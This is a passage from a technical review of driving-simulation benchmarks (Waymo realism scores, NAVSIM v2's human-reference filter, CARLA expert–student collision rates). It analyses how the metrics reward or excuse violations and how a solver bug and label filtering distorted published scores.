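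For collisions, a rough calculation supports the assumption. If ten vehicles in each scenario drove at 36 km/h, each would cover 80 metres in eight seconds, and all the vehicles in the test set would together cover about 35,600 km. Cornelisse and colleagues cite human crash rates from one per 24,800 km in San Francisco to one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States. The whole test set should therefore contain one or two real crashes at most. Waymo selected the recordings from a larger collection, which could raise the number somewhat. But if the software finds hundreds of human collisions, nearly all of them must be errors.

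Real drivers do crash, as the organisers say, but it is hard to tell from these recordings how often. The organisers acknowledge that the dataset contains few examples of rare events and suggest adding more collisions and close calls. Until someone does, a simulator's crash rate has to come from another source, such as the police reports and long-term roadside recordings used for NeuralNDE.

The assumption is weaker for off-road driving, because it depends on which areas the map marks as road. Wang and colleagues note that incomplete maps can make a car entering a parking area appear to cross the road boundary. A realistic model should sometimes make this turn, as the recorded driver did, so counting every such turn as a violation would penalise the model for ordinary human behaviour.

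Raw counts also leave out everything else that makes traffic realistic. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their policies by self-play, in which many copies of a policy drive together and learn from rewards for reaching a destination and penalties for violations. On 10,000 unseen scenarios, an average of 0.44% of road users collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding the many parked or nearly stationary cars raises these rates to about 0.5% and 0.6%. The task was easier than Waymo's because there were no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Each car also knew where its human driver had ended up and disappeared once it got there. The researchers say it is unclear how closely these policies resemble real road users.

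*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows that realism scores and collision rates can rank the same models differently. SMART, an imitation model, has the highest realism score in the paper's comparison, 0.755, but collides more often than two self-play policies that score 0.68 and 0.725. An engineer might prefer SMART if they want varied human behaviour, or self-play if they cannot tolerate accidental crashes.

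The realism score is closer to a collision count than the organisers' argument suggests. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, explain the extra weight on collisions and off-road driving by saying that human drivers almost never do either. If that is true, each simulated violation lowers the likelihood of a recording that contains no violations, and the score and the count disagree only where the recording does contain one. Some other benchmarks avoid part of that disagreement by not penalising violations that the human also committed.

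The 2025 evaluation software also reports raw rates. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) gives collision, off-road and red-light rates beside the likelihood scores. Readers can then see whether a higher score came with fewer violations, but they also need the human rates under the same rules to calculate a rate gap.

### What one recorded future can show

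A driver went through each recorded scenario once. If the recording shows no violation, the chance of one might have been zero or 3%. A recorded violation might have been almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. The 32 simulated runs give a rough estimate of the model's violation rate in that scenario, but the single recording gives no comparable estimate for the human.

Many recordings together do give the overall human rate, provided they are accurate. Suppose that humans violate a property in ten of 1,000 scenarios, with one road user in each, and ignore smoothing. Four models could compare as follows:

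| Model's behaviour | Violation rate | Rate gap | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never violates the property | 0% | −1 point | 0.990 |
| Violates it in 1% of runs in every scenario | 1% | 0 | 0.980 |
| Always violates it in ten scenarios where the human did not | 1% | 0 | 0.980 |
| Always violates it in the same ten scenarios as the human | 1% | 0 | 1.000 |

The last three models have the same rate gap, so only the likelihood shows that the fourth put its violations in the right scenarios. But the likelihood also ranks the first model above the second. If every driver had a 1% chance of a violation in every scenario, the second model would match human behaviour exactly and still rank below a model that never commits a violation.

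This happens because the score averages plain likelihoods over scenarios. If the true chance of a violation is *q* and the model's is *p*, the expected likelihood is

$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

For any *q* below one half, this is highest when *p* is zero. An average of logarithms would be highest when *p* equals *q*, so it would reward a model for having the right rate. Without the smoothing, it would also give an infinite penalty for a violation to which the model assigned zero probability.

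If the evaluation averages logarithms over the road users in a scenario, as the figures for the false departure suggest, the real score lies between these two cases. With six independent road users who each have a 10% chance of a violation, the model scores best with a violation rate of about 7%. The challenge's score is therefore still highest for a model with slightly too few violations, even though the challenge's stated aim is to match the human distribution.

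Grouping scenarios by how often the model leaves the road can show whether its rates are right in risky and safe situations separately, without needing to know the human rate in any single scenario. For example, an analyst could take all the scenarios in which the model leaves the road in about a quarter of its runs and check whether the humans left it in about a quarter of those recordings. This should work for off-road driving if the analyst first removes the recording errors. The whole test set contains perhaps one or two real collisions, which is too few for a useful check of collision rates.

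Likelihoods can also fail for other rare events. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) simulates road users entering and leaving an area, and found that scenarios that nobody entered got the highest likelihood scores. It scores the numbers entering and leaving with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which measures the difference between two whole distributions. For collisions and off-road driving, it averages the divergence with the likelihood, and reports that this follows true realism more closely. Comparing distributions over many scenarios would correct the preference for a model that never makes mistakes, but false collisions in the recordings would still distort the human distribution used as the target.

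## Excusing violations that the human driver also committed

Waymo's likelihood score penalises a safe model whenever the recording contains a violation, even a false one. NAVSIM v2, the 2025 version of the benchmark that scores four-second plans, instead doesn't penalise a learner for violating a property in any scenario where the human driver also violated it. This prevents many unfair penalties, but it also lets a learner repeat the human's mistakes without losing points, and the filtered scores don't show how often that happens.

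### Four-second drives

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from recordings of city driving in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. In each scene, the learner receives camera images, the car's speed and recent movement, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows that path while other vehicles react to it according to simple rules. The learner gets no new images during the four seconds, so this is not a closed-loop test.

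A second stage checks whether the learner can recover from drift. Cao and colleagues rendered images in advance from positions around the point the human reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The learner plans another four seconds from each position. Its second-stage score is an average that gives most weight to the positions closest to where its first plan ended. Its final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

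Across 83 driving programs, this final score had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of eight-second closed-loop drives, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and one comfort measure because the closed-loop simulator does not support them. The correlation is therefore no evidence about lane keeping, the component that the filter changes most.

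In the supplement to their paper, Cao and colleagues define nine components:

| Component | What counts as a failure | Role in the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | The car causes a collision | Multiplier |
| Drivable area (DAC) | The car leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas | Multiplier |
| Driving direction (DDC) | The car travels 6 m or more against traffic within one second; half marks from 2 m | Multiplier |
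| Traffic lights (TLC) | Any corner of the car enters an area closed by a red light | Multiplier |
| Time to collision (TTC) | The predicted time to contact falls below a fixed margin | Weight 5 |
| Progress (EP) | Graded from 0 to 1 against the distance a reference program covers | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | The car stays more than 0.5 m from the lane's centre line for over two seconds, outside junctions | Weight 2 |
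| History comfort (HC) | The ride is too rough, including where the plan takes over from the human | Weight 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Two successive plans differ too much in acceleration or turning | Weight 2 |

Hitting a static object costs less than other at-fault collisions, according to *MORE* (2026), which describes a driving model tested on the benchmark. The combined score, EPDMS, is

$$\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

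A zero on any multiplier makes the whole score zero, whereas failing lane keeping costs at most 2/16, or 12.5 points out of 100.

Before combining the components, the software passes each one through the human-reference filter. For component *m*,

$$\text{filter}_m=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m(\text{human})=0\\ m(\text{learner}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The published formula applies the filter to all nine components. *DriveWLA* (2026), which reports results from the corrected official software, lists only eight, omitting extended comfort.

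### One scene with and without the filter

NAVSIM's scoring documentation, *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)*, gives the example of a car that must briefly enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the human driver passes it at 25 km/h. The driver covers about 7 metres a second against the direction of traffic and so scores zero for direction. The driver also stays away from the lane's centre for more than two seconds and scores zero for lane keeping.

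Three hypothetical learners face the same van. Learner A passes it as the human did, learner B waits behind it, and learner C passes it and then stays in the oncoming lane. All components not shown in the table are 1.

| | Human | Learner A | Learner B | Learner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving direction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Progress | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Combined score without the filter | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
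| Combined score with the filter | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Without the filter, the zero for direction reduces learner A's score to zero, and waiting behind the van scores highest. With the filter, direction and lane keeping both count as 1, and learner A scores (5 + 4.5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.97, as the designers wanted. But learner C gets the same score for staying on the wrong side of the road, because the filter checks only whether the human failed the component, not whether the learner did the same thing or had the same reason.

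The excuse also requires the human to have scored zero. At 15 km/h, the same manoeuvre covers about 4 metres against traffic in a second, which earns half marks. The filter therefore doesn't apply, and a learner that copied this slower and probably safer pass would lose half its combined score.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, scored the human driver in all 103,288 of NAVSIM's training scenes. The human got less than full marks for direction in 2,003 of them. In 876 of those, the human scored zero, so the filter would excuse any learner. In the other 1,127, the human got half marks, and a learner that did exactly the same would still lose half its score.

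### Why a filtered score is not a match rate

For a component with only two possible scores, the human and the learner can combine in four ways:

| Human | Learner | Do they match? | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies | Satisfies | Yes | 1 |
| Satisfies | Violates | No | 0 |
| Violates | Violates | Yes | 1 |
| Violates | Satisfies | No | 1 |

The last row makes the rule one-sided. A learner that drives more safely than the human fails to match, but the filter takes nothing away. The average filtered score over *N* scenes is therefore

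$$F(p)=1-\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: L_i(p)=1 \text{ and } E_i(p)=0\}$$

The filtered score counts only violations the learner added. In the first section's ten invented scenarios, the learner crashed once where the expert did not and never braked abruptly where the expert did not. Its filtered scores would be 90% for collisions and 100% for braking, although its match rate was 80% for both. A learner with no violations and a perfect copy of the expert would both score 100%.

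Excusing violations that the human driver also committed suits a policy meant for the road, but a model of a careless driver could reproduce none of that driver's carelessness and still get a full score on every filtered component.

The combined score penalises caution indirectly. Learner B scored 22 points lower than learner A because it made little progress, even though it committed no violations.

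### What the filter excuses

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter, and their supplement illustrates each. In one scene, a truck hides a traffic light and the dataset wrongly labels it red. The surrounding video frames show it was green, but by that label the human ran a red light. In the other scene, a driver takes a narrow turn past a stationary car. The predicted time to contact briefly drops below the margin, although the manoeuvre is safe and ordinary.

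They also warn that the filter could hide important failures, because "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety". The human scores zero whether the cause is a wrong label, a sensible manoeuvre or a real mistake, and the formula does not distinguish between these cases.

How much this matters depends on how often the human fails. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, scored the recorded human drivers without the filter:

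| Component | Training scenes | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision, drivable area, direction, time to collision | 1.00 each | 1.00 each |
| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Lane keeping | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Progress | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| History comfort | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Extended comfort | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Combined score | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The drivers were trained operators, yet they failed lane keeping in 13% of the test scenes. They also appear to have run a red light in 3%, which is hard to believe given their training and that each drive lasted only four seconds.

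Guo and colleagues' figures help to separate unavoidable failures from avoidable ones. They simulated 16,384 candidate paths in every training scene and recorded which candidates failed each component. The table covers the scenes in which the human scored zero:

| Component | Scenes where the human scored zero | Scenes where no candidate passed either |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 151 |
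| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 1,057 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 386 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 9 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 5 |
| Drivable area | 0 | 0 |

No candidate could avoid about half of the apparent red-light violations. The car was probably already inside the closed area when the scene began, or the label was wrong. Penalising a learner in these cases would give an engineer no useful information, which is a good argument for the filter. For lane keeping, however, at least one candidate passed in 98% of the scenes where the human failed.

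Song and colleagues argue that many of these failures are good driving, such as moving over to leave room for a stopped vehicle. They compared human paths with alternatives that traded lane keeping against progress, and the annotator preferred the human's path in 608 of 663 pairs (91.7%). The pairs include cases in which the human kept to the lane and the alternative did not, so this figure supports their argument less directly than one for the human's lane departures alone would. The annotator, who made all the judgements, was also one of the paper's researchers.

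### A human score that depends on the filter

Readers can easily compare a filtered score with an unfiltered one by mistake. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the human driver at 100% for lane keeping, while Song and colleagues found 87% on the same test set. The filter guarantees the 100% because it excuses all of the human's failures.

Their table gives the human a combined score of 90.3, but its components imply a higher one:

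$$\frac{5(1.000)+5(0.874)+2(1.000)+2(0.981)+2(0.901)}{16}\approx 0.946$$

The human's 99.8% score for direction could lower this figure slightly, to about 94.4. The human row's total of 90.3 is close to the 0.90 that Song and colleagues found without the filter, so the row seems to combine filtered components with an unfiltered total. Guo and colleagues found the same mixture in the scoring software of GTRS, another driving model. In September 2025, NAVSIM's maintainers corrected how their own software calculates the total.

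Xu and colleagues report that their learner scored 90.9, beating the human by 0.6 points. The learner's component scores imply a total of roughly 90, so its score is probably filtered. If both scores were filtered, the human would lead by about three and a half points.

### Recovering the match rate

Scores with and without the filter are more useful together than either is alone. The filter changes a failure to a pass only when the human and the learner both violated the property, so the difference between a learner's two scores is the share of scenes in which both did.

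Guo and colleagues report both scores for GTRS-Dense, a publicly released version of GTRS, on NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes. It kept its lane in 85.8% of scenes without the filter and 96.5% with it. Combining these figures with Song and colleagues' human rate gives the following:

| Lane-keeping outcome | Share of scenes |
|---|---|
| Both violated | 10.7% |
| Only the learner violated | 3.5% |
| Only the human violated | About 2.3% |
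| Neither violated | About 83.5% |

For lane keeping, the rate gap is about +1 percentage point and the match rate is about 94%. The learner violated lane keeping in about 82% of the scenes in which the human did. If it had violated the property equally often but in random scenes, that figure would have been 14%. The figures are approximate because Song and colleagues rounded the human rate to a whole percentage point, so the 82% could be anywhere from 79% to 85%.

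GTRS-Dense repeats most of the human's lane-keeping violations, but it did not necessarily learn them from the human. Both would leave the centre line to pass a parked truck, and both would be recorded as off the line if the map had it in the wrong place.

These figures come from the first stage alone. Cao and colleagues discourage publishing first-stage results as NAVSIM v2 scores because they omit the test of recovery. But the second stage cannot supply a match rate, because its rendered scenes have no recorded human drive (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*).

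### When the filter writes the training labels

GTRS-Dense chooses its path from the fixed list of 16,384 candidates. It learns from simulation labels to predict each candidate's score on each component, then picks the candidate with the best predicted scores. An additional training term rewards imitating the human driver.

The program that generated the labels also applied the filter. If the human failed lane keeping in a scene, the program marked all 16,384 candidates as keeping their lane. Guo and colleagues found that the filter fired in 12,576 of the 103,288 training scenes (12.2%), mostly for lane keeping. In the median scene where lane keeping was excused, 14,391 candidates had failed it before the program changed their labels.

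Few of those candidates resembled the manoeuvre that the filter was meant to excuse. In the scenes where candidates' results had differed, the median of the greatest distance from the centre line was 1.43 metres for the human and 6.09 metres for the relabelled candidates. Only 9% of the relabelled candidates stayed within half a metre of the human's path. The relabelling did less harm than it could have because 82% of the relabelled candidates also failed another check, usually for leaving the drivable area. The remaining 18% had no other failing label on the safety and traffic-rule components.

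The released model is much worse at judging lane keeping in excused scenes, where the human driver also failed it. Guo and colleagues measured the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen candidate that keeps its lane above one that does not, which would be 0.5 by guessing. On test scenes, the median was 0.71 in excused scenes and 0.98 in other scenes with similar numbers of failing candidates.

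Excused scenes could simply be harder to judge, so the researchers also restored the original labels and trained the model further. They ran 300 more training steps from the same starting point, three times with the published labels and three times with the restored ones. The averages over the three runs are:

| Score on test scenes | Published labels | Restored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, filter off | 86.1 | 87.0 |
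| Lane keeping, filter on | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Extended comfort | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Combined score, filter off | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| Combined score, filter on | 89.9 | 89.7 |

With the restored labels, the probability of judging a pair correctly in excused test scenes rose from about 0.71 to between 0.82 and 0.84. Lane keeping improved and comfort fell in all three comparisons. Both changes were larger in the 1,816 test scenes where the human had failed at least one check, with lane keeping rising by 2.5 to 3.5 points and comfort falling by 6.3 to 7.6 points.

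The combined score does not distinguish the two versions, because a gain on one component can cancel a loss on another. Lane keeping and extended comfort each have a weight of 2/16, so their changes contribute about +0.1 and −0.3 points before the multipliers. Runs with identical labels but different random seeds differed by up to 0.28 points.

The filtered lane-keeping score also leaves out about half of the improvement. Violations fell by 0.9 points overall, but roughly 0.4 points of that came from scenes where the human had also violated the property, and the filter gives every learner a full score in those scenes.

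Whether the restored labels are better depends on whether the goal is to keep the lane or to imitate the human. In the scenes where the human had failed a check, the retrained learners kept their lanes slightly more often, but their paths were on average 5 to 8 centimetres further from the human's. Guo and colleagues also tried leaving the excused labels out of training. This raised lane keeping by 0.2 to 0.3 points with no clear loss of comfort, but by 530 steps the gain was no longer distinguishable from noise.

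All these learners started from a model already trained on the filtered labels. Training from scratch on the original labels could have a larger effect, but nobody has reported that experiment.

### When the software fails for everyone

The filter works as intended only if the human driver's score of zero results from something about the scene. Wei and colleagues found a software setup in which a numerical error produced the zero instead.

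Before simulating a plan, NAVSIM's software estimates the car's speed and steering from the planned positions by solving a system of equations. In the audited library versions, the default solver could return impossible answers. In one case it gave a starting speed of −491 metres a second instead of about 12.5, which sent the simulated car off the map. In a 32-scene test, for plans that ended about 20 metres from the start, the simulated car finished a median of 5 kilometres away.

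The recorded human path goes through the same calculation, so the simulated human also left the road and the lane. The filter then excused every learner for doing the same. It excused few collisions, because the simulated human was several kilometres off the road and so rarely hit anyone.

To see what the scores still measured, Wei and colleagues tested a blind program that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. It scored 79.6 on the 12,146 test scenes, compared with 74.0 for the recorded human and 67.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based program. For the blind program, the filter turned failures into passes in more than 99.9% of the checks on drivable area, direction and lane keeping.

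Turning the filter off exposed the failure but did not produce a usable ranking. The human and the blind program both fell to 0.00, and PDM-Closed to 0.09. Replacing the solver and leaving the filter on did restore a sensible order, as the results for another 450 scenes show:

| Setup, with the filter on | Blind program | Human | PDM-Closed | Scenes where the human fails drivable area, direction or lane keeping |
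|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited setup, default solver | 81.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 100% |
| Audited setup, direct solver | 43.9 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 12.9% |
| Audited setup, Hermitian solver | 45.7 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 9.1% |
| Newer libraries, default solver | 12.5 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 0% |

The numerical error therefore triggered the problem, and the filter turned it into credit for the policy. In the lower three rows, no simulated car ran away, yet the human's failure rate in the last column still ranged from 0% to 12.9%. A gap between the policy's failure rate and the human's in one of these setups could therefore disappear or change sign in another.

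The same error does not explain Guo and colleagues' results. On their hardware, changing the solver left every human score identical, and none of the 103,288 simulated human drives ran away. They did find a related problem on a newer Intel processor, where the label generator did not reproduce the complete published labels in any of 4,992 scenes. When they forced one numerical library to use the routines it had used on the older processor, 4,991 scenes matched.

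Papers rarely state their library versions, so the number of published results affected by the solver failure is unknown. Wei and colleagues rescored one public set of two-stage results and got 41.74 with the newer libraries and 0.0 with the faulty setup. The reported score was 41.7, so at least that result came from working software.

They still think the filter corrects false penalties, because the human driver's score fell to zero without it. Guo and colleagues note that this drop happened in the faulty setup. In their own tests, where the software was stable, removing the filter lowered GTRS-Dense's combined score only from 90.0 to 86.6.

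Wei and colleagues recommend that anyone using such a filter publish how often it turns a failure into a pass and how often the human fails each component. With those two figures and the filtered score, readers can calculate a match rate for any yes/no component.

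## Why students of the same quality of expert can have different collision rates

Experiments in the CARLA simulator show that two experts with the same collision rate can produce learners with very different collision rates. The expert in CARLA is usually a program, so researchers can run it on the same routes as its learners, rewrite it, and train new learners on the result. In NAVSIM, a human drove each scene once, so researchers can't test what a learner would have learned if that human had braked later.

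### Infractions per kilometre

The usual expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PDM-Lite also reads which staged hazard is coming and applies special rules to some hazards. The learned policy, called the student, usually has to reproduce this driving from cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

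CARLA's software counts infractions by type, including collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, running red lights and stop signs, leaving the road or the route, and getting stuck. Dividing each count by the distance driven gives a rate per kilometre. This matters because students often fail to finish a route, and one that stops early has fewer chances to hit anything. CARLA's official driving score rewards stopping early on long routes, because it multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for every infraction. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) raised a student's score from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100 by making it stop after about a kilometre.

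A rate also depends on how CARLA defines violations. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, inspected 110 red-light violations by a policy that had learned by trial and error, without an expert. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the junction by then, whereas the training program had penalised only touching the line during red. They also watched 117 stop-sign violations and judged 14% dangerous. In most of the others, the car did not need to give way to anyone.

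Jaeger and colleagues print rates for both an expert and its student, though for only three types of infraction. They used Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with between 5 and 21 staged hazards. The student, PlanT, has an easier task than most because it receives the position and size of every object instead of camera images. In the leaderboard's usual unit, infractions per kilometre, the results are:

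| Infraction | Expert (PDM-Lite) | Student (PlanT) | Rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.00 | 0.07 | +0.07 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.18 | 0.43 | +0.25 |
| Driving much slower than traffic | 7.67 | 3.18 | −4.49 |

The student hit other vehicles 2.4 times as often as the expert, PDM-Lite, but held up traffic less than half as often. These differences may be connected, since PDM-Lite averaged only 12.5 km/h and Jaeger and colleagues suggest that its slow driving helps it avoid collisions.

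### One expert, several collision rates

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, trained an improved version of this student on PDM-Lite's driving, using a dataset of about the same size. On the same routes, its rate of pedestrian collisions was 0.03 instead of 0.07. They also compared ways for the network to express its plan, keeping the expert, the recordings and the inputs the same. These are the collision rates on CARLA's 20 validation routes, which average 12.4 km:

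| What the network outputs | Vehicle collisions | Collisions with fixed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Positions at set times | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| A path and a target speed | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| A path and positions at set times | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Changing the output format more than halved the vehicle collisions, and the format with the fewest vehicle collisions did not have the fewest collisions with fixed objects. The expert's collision rates were the same throughout, so no one could have predicted these differences from them.

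Zimmerlin and colleagues changed the expert instead. By default, PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is about to step into its path, even if a parked vehicle still hides most of them from the camera. They adjusted its settings so that it braked later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from the pedestrian, who was by then in plain view. Students trained on the adjusted driving had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions, although the expert's own pedestrian collision rate did not change.

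The paper gives the ratio but not the two rates, so its precision is hard to judge. But a fourfold difference between students of equally safe experts is large enough that an expert's violation rate can't be used to predict its student's. Guo and colleagues see a parallel with NAVSIM's filter, because in both cases a choice about the reference driver can change what a learner is trained on without showing up in the driver's own score.

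### When the expert acts on hidden information

Zimmerlin and colleagues think the later braking helped because it gave the student a clear signal to learn from. The general problem is called the imitation gap, which *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) defines as a difference between what the expert and the learner can observe. It makes imitation fail when the expert's behaviour is no longer best for someone with the learner's view.

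An invented example shows how this leads to a collision. A car approaches a parked van at 36 km/h, and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead is about to step out from behind it. The simulator gives the expert the pedestrian's position, so the expert starts braking immediately at a gentle 1.9 m/s² and stops four metres short. The student's camera shows only a van. Suppose that one van in 20 hides a pedestrian and that the student minimises squared error. Its best prediction for an image of a van is then the average of what the expert did in such images:

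$$\tfrac{1}{20}\times 1.9+\tfrac{19}{20}\times 0\approx 0.1\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The student therefore barely slows down. When the pedestrian comes into view at 15 metres, it is still travelling at about 35 km/h, whereas the expert had slowed to 23 km/h. If the student then copies the expert's gentle braking, it hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. To stop four metres short, it would have to brake at 4.4 m/s², and the recordings contain no example of braking that hard. More recordings of the same expert would not help, because the average would still be 0.1.

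An expert that waits until the pedestrian is visible has to brake at 4.5 m/s² from 15 metres away. It also stops four metres short, so its collision rate is the same, but the pedestrian is now in the image when it brakes. This improvement requires harder braking, which matters if hard braking is also a property of interest. In this scenario, the second expert always exceeds the 3 m/s² threshold that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used for highway driving, which the first expert never does.

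Grislain and colleagues isolated the effect in a small maze. The expert always received the location of the goal, but the learner received it only when the goal was close. The learner's best strategy was to explore, but it never learned to because the expert never explored. When the expert had the same limited view as the learner, ordinary behavioural cloning reached the best possible result.

Their main experiment used recorded human driving from Waymo. A learner controlled one car for about eight seconds in each of 44,097 scenarios. The researchers restricted its view in several ways and trained it either by cloning alone or by cloning plus a small penalty for collisions and leaving the road. The table gives the share of scenarios with each violation, averaged over three training runs:

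| Learner's view | Collision, cloning | Collision, with penalty | Off-road, cloning | Off-road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Random error of about 3 m in its own position | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Within 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Within 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
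| Within 4 m, in a 120° cone | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Grislain and colleagues conclude that the imitation gap explains why cloning fails and why adding a penalty helps, but the collision rates support this only weakly. Limiting the learner's view to four metres, barely past the car's own bumpers, raised the collision rate by only two or three percentage points from the 22% measured with the full view. Two of the narrow views even lowered the off-road rate. Since the human drivers almost never crashed, most of the gap between their collision rate and the learner's must have another source, such as compounding error or replayed traffic that cannot react to the learner.

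The penalty also reduced collision rates least for the two learners with four-metre views, although they lacked the most information. Grislain and colleagues point out that even the full recordings omit things a human driver perceives, such as a horn, but the experiment does not measure how much these omissions matter. The researchers also noticed that learners trained with the penalty braked hard when something entered their view, whereas the humans had anticipated it and slowed smoothly. The penalty may therefore have reduced collisions while widening the gap between learners and humans in hard braking.

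### Experts that are easier to copy

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the expert around what the student can observe. It distinguishes three mismatches between them. The expert reacts to road users that the student's sensors don't capture. It also knows exact speeds and accelerations, so it can pass through gaps that would be too risky for a student that has only estimates. And it follows a detailed route, while the student receives a single point ahead and has to guess which lane to take.

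To reduce the first mismatch, they made PDM-Lite ignore road users that the student's camera could not see, given the weather and time of day. To reduce the second, they made it brake for visible hazards nearby, even if it had not predicted a collision, and drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. They also made it treat other vehicles as larger than they were when it turned across oncoming traffic. They then recorded the same amount of driving as before on the same roads and trained the same student design on it.

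The student's driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1, averaged over three training runs, while the expert's stayed at 73. This is weaker evidence than the pedestrian result, because two experts with the same total score can differ in individual rates. The original expert completed 100% of its routes and the new one 93%, so the new expert probably lost fewer points to infractions. Some of the student's improvement may therefore come from copying a safer expert.

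Nguyen and colleagues then worked on the third mismatch. Removing a network component that tied the steering too closely to the target point raised the score to 40.7, and supplying three target points instead of one raised it to 42.1. Most types of infraction became rarer, but route deviations increased. The old student had steered straight towards its target point whenever it strayed, which was crude but returned it to the route. With more data, a larger network and additional sensors, their best student reached 62, still 11 points below the expert.

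### Finding the cause of a rate gap

Missing information is only one reason a learner might violate a property more often than its expert. Testing for the causes in the following order puts the experiments that require retraining last.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenario mix | Compare both drivers within each type of scenario | The gap disappears |
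| Compounding error | Start the learner from the expert's position, just before the expert reacts | The learner copes from there but fails when it drives the whole route |
| Missing information | Retrain the learner with the hidden quantity as an input | The gap shrinks |
| Too few examples | Retrain with more, and more varied, recordings of the event | The gap shrinks as examples are added |

Identical drivers can have different collision rates if they are tested on different mixes of scenarios. Suppose that both collide in 1% of runs on straight roads and 10% of runs with a left turn. If left turns make up a tenth of the expert's test and half of the learner's, their collision rates will be 1.9% and 5.5%. Real rates vary this much between tests. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), the driving model InterFuser ran between 0.11 and 0.69 red lights per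 kilometre, depending on the benchmark. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 1.21 vehicle collisions per kilometre for a student on CARLA's training routes and 1.63 on its validation routes, although the validation town was probably also less familiar to the student.

Two drivers given the same routes can still face different hazards. A student that gets stuck halfway never meets the later ones. CARLA also times some hazards by the speed of the car under test. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe a parked car that pulls out in front of the student. If the student anticipates this and brakes early, the parked car pulls out later than it ever did in the training data, and the student accelerates into it.

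The test for compounding error resembles the one that Gao and colleagues ran on junction turns, where a model's plans went wrong far more often from positions it had reached itself than from those the human had reached. The starting moment matters because, once the expert has reacted, the car's position and angle can reveal what the expert decided. PDM-Lite pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that their student had learned to treat its own angle on the road as a sign that the way was clear. When they rotated it by 10 to 15 degrees, it planned to drive on at normal speed towards oncoming traffic. This student would look competent in a test that started halfway through the expert's manoeuvre. If compounding error is the cause, the remedies are DAgger or, as Kieto describes, adding noise to the expert's driving so that the recordings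 include recoveries.

If the learner fails even from the expert's position, the next possible cause to check is missing information. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions, scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, slightly above its expert's 73, whereas the camera-and-lidar student that Nguyen and colleagues started from scored 22.5. The two networks differ in other ways, but most of that student's deficit on these routes probably comes from perception. On the harder validation routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 against the expert's 61.6 on a distance-adjusted driving score, so exact object positions are not enough to match the expert there. In one type of scenario, the expert allowed for roadside fences when making room for oncoming vehicles, but the student received no information about fences and kept hitting them.

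When adding an input to the learner is impractical, researchers can instead restrict the expert to the learner's view, as Nguyen and colleagues did. This requires the expert to be a program.

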